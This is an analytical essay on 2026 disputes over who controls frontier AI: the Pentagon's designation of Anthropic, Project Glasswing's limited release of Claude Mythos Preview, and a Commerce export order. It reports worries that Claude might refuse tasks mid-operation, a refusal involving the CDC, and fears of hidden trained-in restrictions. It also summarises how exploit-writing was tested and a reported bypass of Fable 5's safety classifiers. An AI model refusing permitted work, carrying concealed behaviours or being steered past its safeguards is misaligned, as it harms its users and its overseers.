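On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

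The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". Anthropic's refusal hadn't kept frontier AI out of the military. A supplier's limit only binds the military if the other suppliers insist on it too, just as Szilard's secrecy pact needed every laboratory to agree.

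### What a supply-chain risk is

Hegseth made the designation under two laws on March 3. Congress passed the older one after worrying in 2010 that attackers could plant faults in military computer systems through the globalised industry that supplies them. That law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

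The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt its use. Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither lets him bar defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, and the government later conceded that this part of his announcement had no basis in statute.

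In a four-page memorandum giving the department's reasons, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The California court found that the warning rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what the military asks it to do. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the department tests before using. Anthropic owned Claude, but the department controlled the copy it was running. The two limits were promises in a contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce them on that copy.

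The government then argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden restrictions reflecting Anthropic's moral judgments. This concern is harder to dismiss, because nobody can yet fully inspect what training has put into a model. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its remaining objection was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

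### Two courts

Anthropic sued on March 9 in California and in Washington. It needed two cases because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law while the case continued. The injunction restored the situation before February 27 and left the department free to switch suppliers by lawful means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war. The United States was fighting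 Iran at the time.

Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their posts. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand, and that a company that openly insists on a contract term isn't an adversary planning sabotage under the older law.

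The department's paperwork was also poor. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Department regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael provided it while he was still negotiating the contract. The law required Hegseth to discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress, but he didn't. Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

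On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by training it to refuse some tasks, and that the 2018 law applies regardless of motive. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him. He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI, and that the process was fair enough because the company received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision.

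Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat, and that Congress had meant the law to be used against sabotage, not against an American company that is open about its restrictions.

The majority's reading fits the words "any person", but the evidence of danger was weak. The refusal that the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Under the majority's reading, a secretary could also apply the label to almost any developer after a disagreement, because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests.

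Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse said it would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

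At the start of December, a permanent injunction blocked the designation under the older law, but the one under the 2018 law remained in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the government can't enforce the wider ban.

The label hasn't ruined Anthropic. The company had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but the March injunction blocked most of them. In November its shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A smaller supplier threatened with the same measures would probably have given in.

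### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters can replace the politicians who control the armed forces, but not Anthropic's management. Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces, an elected president commands them, and courts can review what they do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

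A commander can't plan an operation that relies on a tool if its supplier may decide that the operation falls outside the terms of use, and soldiers could die if the tool refused in the middle of a battle. The principle also can't depend on whether people like the particular limits. Those who approve of Anthropic's restrictions might object to a supplier that forbade the use of its model to defend Taiwan.

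In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate what it buys, but objects that the state punished it for saying no. If a supplier that declines a sale can lose its other government customers and be named a danger to the country, the state is giving orders rather than negotiating. Such punishment would also teach the people who know a model's weaknesses best to keep quiet about them. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

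These arguments mostly don't conflict, because one is about who decides what the military does and the other is about what may happen to a company that won't take part. The department could have protected its authority by ending the contract and buying from OpenAI, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. Even Thayer says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The government had one further reason to act, because other contractors had built Claude into what they sold it. But Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and the department never explained why those rules weren't enough. On the facts of 2026, Anthropic has the better case.

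### If the system decided wars

That conclusion depends on Claude being replaceable. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Suppose instead that one company had a system that would decide a war, and that no rival could match it. If its managers refused to sell it, they would be choosing whether their country won. No state would accept that from a private company, and it's hard to argue that one should. A company's right to refuse is therefore easiest to defend when the government can buy a comparable system elsewhere.

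The government's argument is also weaker because "all lawful purposes" restricts the executive less than the phrase suggests. The executive makes the first decision about what is lawful, often in secret, and courts defer to it on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did. As with a national project, this becomes more dangerous once AI replaces the people who might refuse an illegal order. Surveillance of a whole population once required a huge staff, but with AI it might need only a few officials and a model that never refuses a request. If the supplier has also removed its restrictions, few safeguards remain to protect the public from those officials.

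So neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should have final authority over a decisive system. Congress could pass laws limiting autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. These limits would bind the Pentagon and every supplier equally, and a contractor that wanted them wouldn't need a veto. This approach follows from the government's own argument that elected officials should decide, since members of Congress are elected too. However, legislation is slow, and Congress can only regulate uses it knows about.

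Hegseth's two threats also suit very different situations. A state that thought a system was decisive would take it rather than ban it from its own army, and the Defense Production Act is the closest thing to a legal means of doing so. By choosing the designation instead, the department showed that it thought it could manage without Claude. A developer with a more powerful model should expect the government to threaten to use the Act.

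### Which government?

The two threats also contradicted each other, because one assumed that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it. The government continued to contradict itself after the designation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, which the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using.

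Lin took Michael's email and the interest in Mythos as signs that the government didn't really fear sabotage. She is probably right, though some of the government's behaviour has an innocent explanation. A military that depends on a tool can't remove it overnight, and that dependence is a good reason to worry about the supplier. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a company can also be too restrictive for weapons work and still useful for finding flaws in software. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". But if the only risk is that Claude will sometimes refuse, an order to every federal agency, including those with no role in defence, is much too broad.

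The episode also makes it hard to treat the government as a single decision-maker. Within about two months, the president banned the company, the secretary labelled it, his under secretary tried to close a deal with it, a judge suspended the ban, and other officials sought its newest model. Congress received notice of the designation without the explanation the law required. A developer that wants to hand over a dangerous system must therefore decide which officials will receive it and under what law, because the office it trusts may not end up in control.

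## Claude Mythos Preview: a company decides who gets a dangerous model

On April 7, 2026, less than two weeks after a judge suspended the government's ban on its products, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell. The model could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to about fifty organisations it chose, so that they could fix their software before criminals and hostile states had anything similar. No law required Anthropic to restrict the model or specified who should get it, so this is the clearest recent case of a small group deciding a model's fate.

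### What Anthropic found

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about, so no repair, or patch, exists for it. Many zero-days used to go undiscovered for years because few people had the skill to find them, and turning one into a working attack took even more skill.

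*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a security vulnerability and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration. The researchers ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to discard reports that were correct but unimportant.

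Mythos Preview's biggest improvement was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read), the researchers graded each crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

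One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total. The model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack, so other developers' models will probably gain it too as they improve.

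Outsiders could check little of this in April. Owners had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents, and promised to release the documents later. Outsiders could then use the hashes to confirm that Anthropic already had the documents in April. Some of the examples were less alarming than they sounded. Automated tools had run one faulty line in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, five million times without detecting the flaw, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

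### The list

Eleven outside organisations joined the programme, called Project Glasswing, at its launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), participants were to use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source code, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

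Anthropic withheld the model because it had no safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, which can look much like useful ones.

Anthropic expected the capability to spread. Jack Clark, its policy chief, said that Mythos wasn't a "special model", as Fortune (2026) reported. He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese open-weight models to catch up a year to eighteen months after that. Limiting access was therefore a way to give defenders more time, and whether the decision was right depends largely on how they used that time.

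The choice of partners seemed sensible, since a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who uses them. But Anthropic had a stake in the choice, because some of the organisations that got access first were its business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also distributed the model to participants through their cloud services.

### Who in government knew

In March, before Anthropic was ready to announce the model, Fortune found a draft announcement that the company had left in a public database. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by launch day, Anthropic had privately warned top officials that the model made large cyberattacks that year significantly more likely. On a call about a week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned Amodei, Altman and other technology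 executives about AI security, according to *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (The Star, 2026).

Anthropic also briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A company official said the briefings came before the limited release and covered both attack and defence, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*.

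On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest American banks and urged them to use the model to look for weaknesses in their systems. The meeting produced no rules and no written record. Ovais Rehman Shah, a law student, points out in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that this left five bank chiefs with a serious official warning and no indication of what it required them to do.

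An agency could also be briefed on the model without getting access to it. Two weeks after the launch, the National Security Agency and the Commerce centre had access but CISA did not, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and the president wanted to cut its budget by up to $707 million more. In June, federal technology officials were complaining privately that the White House's cyber office hadn't told them enough about how to use the model, Defense One (2026) reported. By July, CISA was using the model to audit government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

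The government knew about Mythos Preview before the public did, unlike the American government with fission in early 1939. But it had no procedure for acting on what it knew, and the agency responsible for civilian defence got the model months after the software companies did.

### What the partners did with the time

After about a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic's update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

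Anthropic meanwhile scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The figures for these are more useful than the headline number, because they include the errors and show how far the repairs had got by May 22:

| Stage | Serious vulnerabilities (high or critical) |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws, of any severity, among those checked | 1,587 (91%) |
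| Confirmed as serious among those checked | 1,094 (62%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About one warning in eleven was false, and more than a third of those checked were either false or less serious than the model had rated them. That is a good record for an automated tool. But maintainers were known to have fixed only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The figure is low partly because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

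Finding flaws faster than people can fix them puts users at risk. A patch shows a skilled reader where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits while many users had yet to install the repair. Once attackers have such a model, they can try to exploit every patched flaw before everyone has updated. The extra months that Anthropic secured therefore helped most the companies that can find flaws, fix them and distribute the repairs themselves, and did least for a small hospital running old software.

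On June 2 Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It now expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the best available tools, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

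### Was the model as dangerous as Anthropic claimed?

Altman called the company's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". A company that says its product is too powerful to sell does get a lot of free publicity, so the claim needed an outside check.

The best review of Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had considered the two models equal, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

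The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Glasswing had paid for far more searching than anyone had done before, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up Aisle showed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners.

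Other users had mixed results too. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks saw a false alarm rate of about 30% across its products when it used Mythos alongside two other models. The rate fell as the company gave the models more information about the systems they were searching.

On balance, this evidence supports the decision to withhold the model. The clearest advance was in writing attacks, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do, because a defender who has found a flaw can repair it without writing an attack. The same evidence also suggests that an organisation left off the list still had some means of defending itself. Customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool built on its public models.

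### Leaks and contracts

A handful of unauthorised users in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information hackers had obtained in an earlier breach of another company. Two weeks later they still had access but hadn't used the model for attacks. This may be the same incident as the two-week breach by contractors at data-labelling firms that spring.

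David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the article, thought a leak was inevitable because giving a few dozen large companies access means giving it to thousands of people. He inferred that China must have gained access too, which is a guess, but a plausible one if a chat group could do it.

The contracts also included confidentiality terms that limited what Glasswing partners could say about their findings. In a letter of May 18, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that a large hospital with access to the model should be free to warn smaller ones that ran similar software. His office's *RELEASE* (2026), published the same day, credited the letter with changing Anthropic's mind. That is doubtful, because the terms had already changed the week before, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*.

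Anthropic replied that Glasswing had never had a special non-disclosure agreement and that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026). This is plausible, since few companies want others to announce holes in their products. But it also shows that the terms protected the interests of the partners, who had a say in the contracts when the smaller hospitals did not. Under the new terms, partners could share their findings with other firms, government agencies, open-source maintainers and even journalists, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

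### The White House and the European Union

At the end of April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of around 120. The White House objected on security grounds and also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing down the government's use, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic answered that computing power was "not a constraint".

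The security objection was reasonable, since Anthropic was investigating a leak that week. The other objection is harder to defend, because officials were asking Anthropic to keep other defenders waiting partly so that the government could use the model more. Treasury and other agencies were seeking access, and the White House was considering an executive action that would clear the way for government use despite the Pentagon's designation. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes how an administration that had wanted to leave AI companies alone was now shaping who could use their best systems.

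Reports say the White House opposed the expansion, but they don't describe a legal order. Five weeks later, after several weeks of working with the government on the expansion, Anthropic gave access to about twice as many organisations as it had first proposed. Anthropic had the formal power to decide, but it didn't want to defy the White House, which it needed for other things. No statute defined the White House's influence over who got access, so nobody outside could tell how strong that influence was or challenge it.

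European governments had less influence. The early participants were mostly American, although Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and some British banks got access. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access because the model was finding flaws in software that European banks relied on, and nobody in an EU institution could see those flaws. The European Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic and sent officials to San Francisco. The company didn't offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, until the end of May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. The EU has a detailed law on AI, but the law couldn't make an American company share a model it hadn't put on the European market.

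After the offer, the two sides still had to agree on conditions, including how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while the agency used the model, as Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* explains. An American export order then interrupted all foreign access. ENISA began testing only about three months after the offer, and it got Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but not the newer 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

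Anthropic may have had good reasons for caution, since a body that serves 27 governments has many people who could leak. But the EU's experience shows how quickly even allies can go from asking who controls a model to wanting their own. While the EU waited, two French companies, the bank BNP Paribas and the developer Mistral, began work on a European alternative, much as Britain set out to build its own bomb after 1946.

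### Who gets defended first

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the prominent security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie accept that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but they object to the company making the decision. The first of their three points is that the public couldn't judge whether withholding the model was justified, because Anthropic had published the model's successes but not how often it raised false alarms. Anthropic partly answered this five weeks later with its May figures, though it chose what to publish and when.

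They also thought the list would leave gaps. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and Linux, and the partners mostly made such software. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems are less familiar to the model. An attacker who knew one of these fields well could supply the missing expertise and use the model's reasoning to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would never look for. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted funded access for academics and specialists in these fields.

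Their main objection is about legitimacy, because a private company was choosing "which pieces of our critical global infrastructure get defended first". If it overlooked the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed would have had no say in the choice. They don't think a democratic society should leave that choice to a for-profit corporation, and they call for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of performance figures.

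Anthropic's account of the June expansion supports Schneier and Lie's point about the gaps. It lists power, water and healthcare among the industries that the first group had not represented well, and these are close to the examples the pair gave in April. Organisations in these industries waited eight weeks longer for access than Apple and Microsoft did.

The obvious reply is that somebody had to choose quickly. Rivals were perhaps months behind, so a long public consultation would have used up the head start it was meant to allocate. Giving everyone access at once would have given attackers access too, and even the broader access that Schneier and Lie wanted carries some of this risk. One reader of the essay asked what would happen when professors shared the model with their graduate students, which is a fair question after the leak on launch day.

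It is also hard to name a public body that should have decided instead. CISA was shrinking and had no access to the model. The Treasury warned the banks but put nothing in writing. The White House opposed giving more organizations access, partly to protect its own supply, and the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic couldn't be trusted. Congress had passed no law on the subject. Any of these bodies might have made a worse choice than Anthropic did, and most would have decided later.

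These replies justify Anthropic's decision to act in April, but not an indefinite right to keep deciding who gets the model. Urgency is a good reason to skip a consultation for a few weeks, but publishing the criteria for admission, letting outsiders audit the results and giving those left out a way to appeal would not have delayed any patches. Anthropic acknowledged part of this at the launch, when it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be ideal for such work in the medium term.

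### OpenAI's alternative

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI made a different choice and expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual security professionals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) lists "democratized access" first among the programme's principles.

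The difference was smaller than it looks from the numbers, because joining the programme didn't guarantee access to the model. According to *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026), only the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, and at first these consisted of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI was also probably taking a smaller risk with each user it admitted, if Epoch AI is right that even GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

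Still, the two companies chose who got access differently. Anthropic considered whose code would do the most damage if it failed, and invited the organisations responsible for it. OpenAI took applications and checked who the applicants were and why they wanted access. Individuals could apply through ChatGPT, so someone who maintained an obscure medical device could at least ask. This partly addresses Schneier and Lie's complaint about expertise, but it creates more accounts that somebody could steal or misuse. Their complaint about legitimacy remains, since OpenAI also wrote the rules and judged the applications.

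Anthropic later widened access as well. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards, but the government promptly suspended it. In October it opened a larger verification programme, in which security teams could apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels. Six months after the launch, many more people could apply for Anthropic's most capable models, but Anthropic still decided who got them.

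## The export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a government takes the decision

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's two most capable models, and for the first two weeks no customer could use them. The government did this through a letter from the commerce secretary, without buying the company or taking the weights. The letter required a licence before any foreigner could use the models. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

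### A voluntary framework

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for vetting the most capable models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan. Agencies would develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The developer would then offer the model to "trusted partners", chosen with the government, before releasing it to the public.

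The order includes a clause stating that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had secured the clause because he thought licensing would lead to "regulatory capture" by the biggest developers, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). It therefore didn't exist yet when Anthropic launched its new models a week after the order.

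### From the launch to the lifting

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic gave the US government a preview before the release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped probe the safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

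Amazon's researchers then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so officials had reason to take the report seriously. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays a similar account from Sacks, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

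At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company now needed an "individually-validated license" to supply either model to any foreign country or any "foreign person", wherever located. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its other models stayed online.

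On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it. Fable 5 remained blocked. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

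He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised designated government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It also promised to tell officials quickly about any significant new way past the safeguards. The company said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests during routine programming.

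### How an export control works

Export controls let a state require a licence before goods, software or knowledge reach foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department does this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security usually publishes rules that list controlled items, and exporters check what they sell against the list.

The bureau can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it published a broader rule. Lutnick used such a letter to cover every foreigner in the world.

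A company can also export technology without sending anything abroad. If it shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule applies to an engineer on a temporary work visa, but not to citizens or permanent residents. It makes sense for a blueprint, which an engineer could memorise and take home.

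Deemed exports of an AI model could happen constantly without anyone noticing. A guide published by Mondaq warned companies that had built Fable 5 into their internal tools that a foreign employee or contractor might access the model through those tools without logging in to Anthropic's service.

### Does using a model count as an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that the answer depends on what the government is trying to control. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on the weights would affect foreign employees who work with them but not ordinary users.

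The government could instead treat the model's answers as exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped a foreigner build such software might need a licence. But a recipe or a translation wouldn't, and Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, regardless of what users asked them.

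That leaves access to the running model, where the legal argument is weakest. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the weights, the design or the source code, so nobody has released them. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it.

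Commerce could reply that access amounts to a slow release, because a foreign laboratory can distil a model from its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can barely read. A determined expert can work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make object code a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access one. This is a good reading of the rules, but distillation is a serious practical problem, and Congress may well want to close the gap.

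Lutnick also cited a provision on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked on June 18 what evidence there was of such a military use. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the law requires before it identifies a technology for control.

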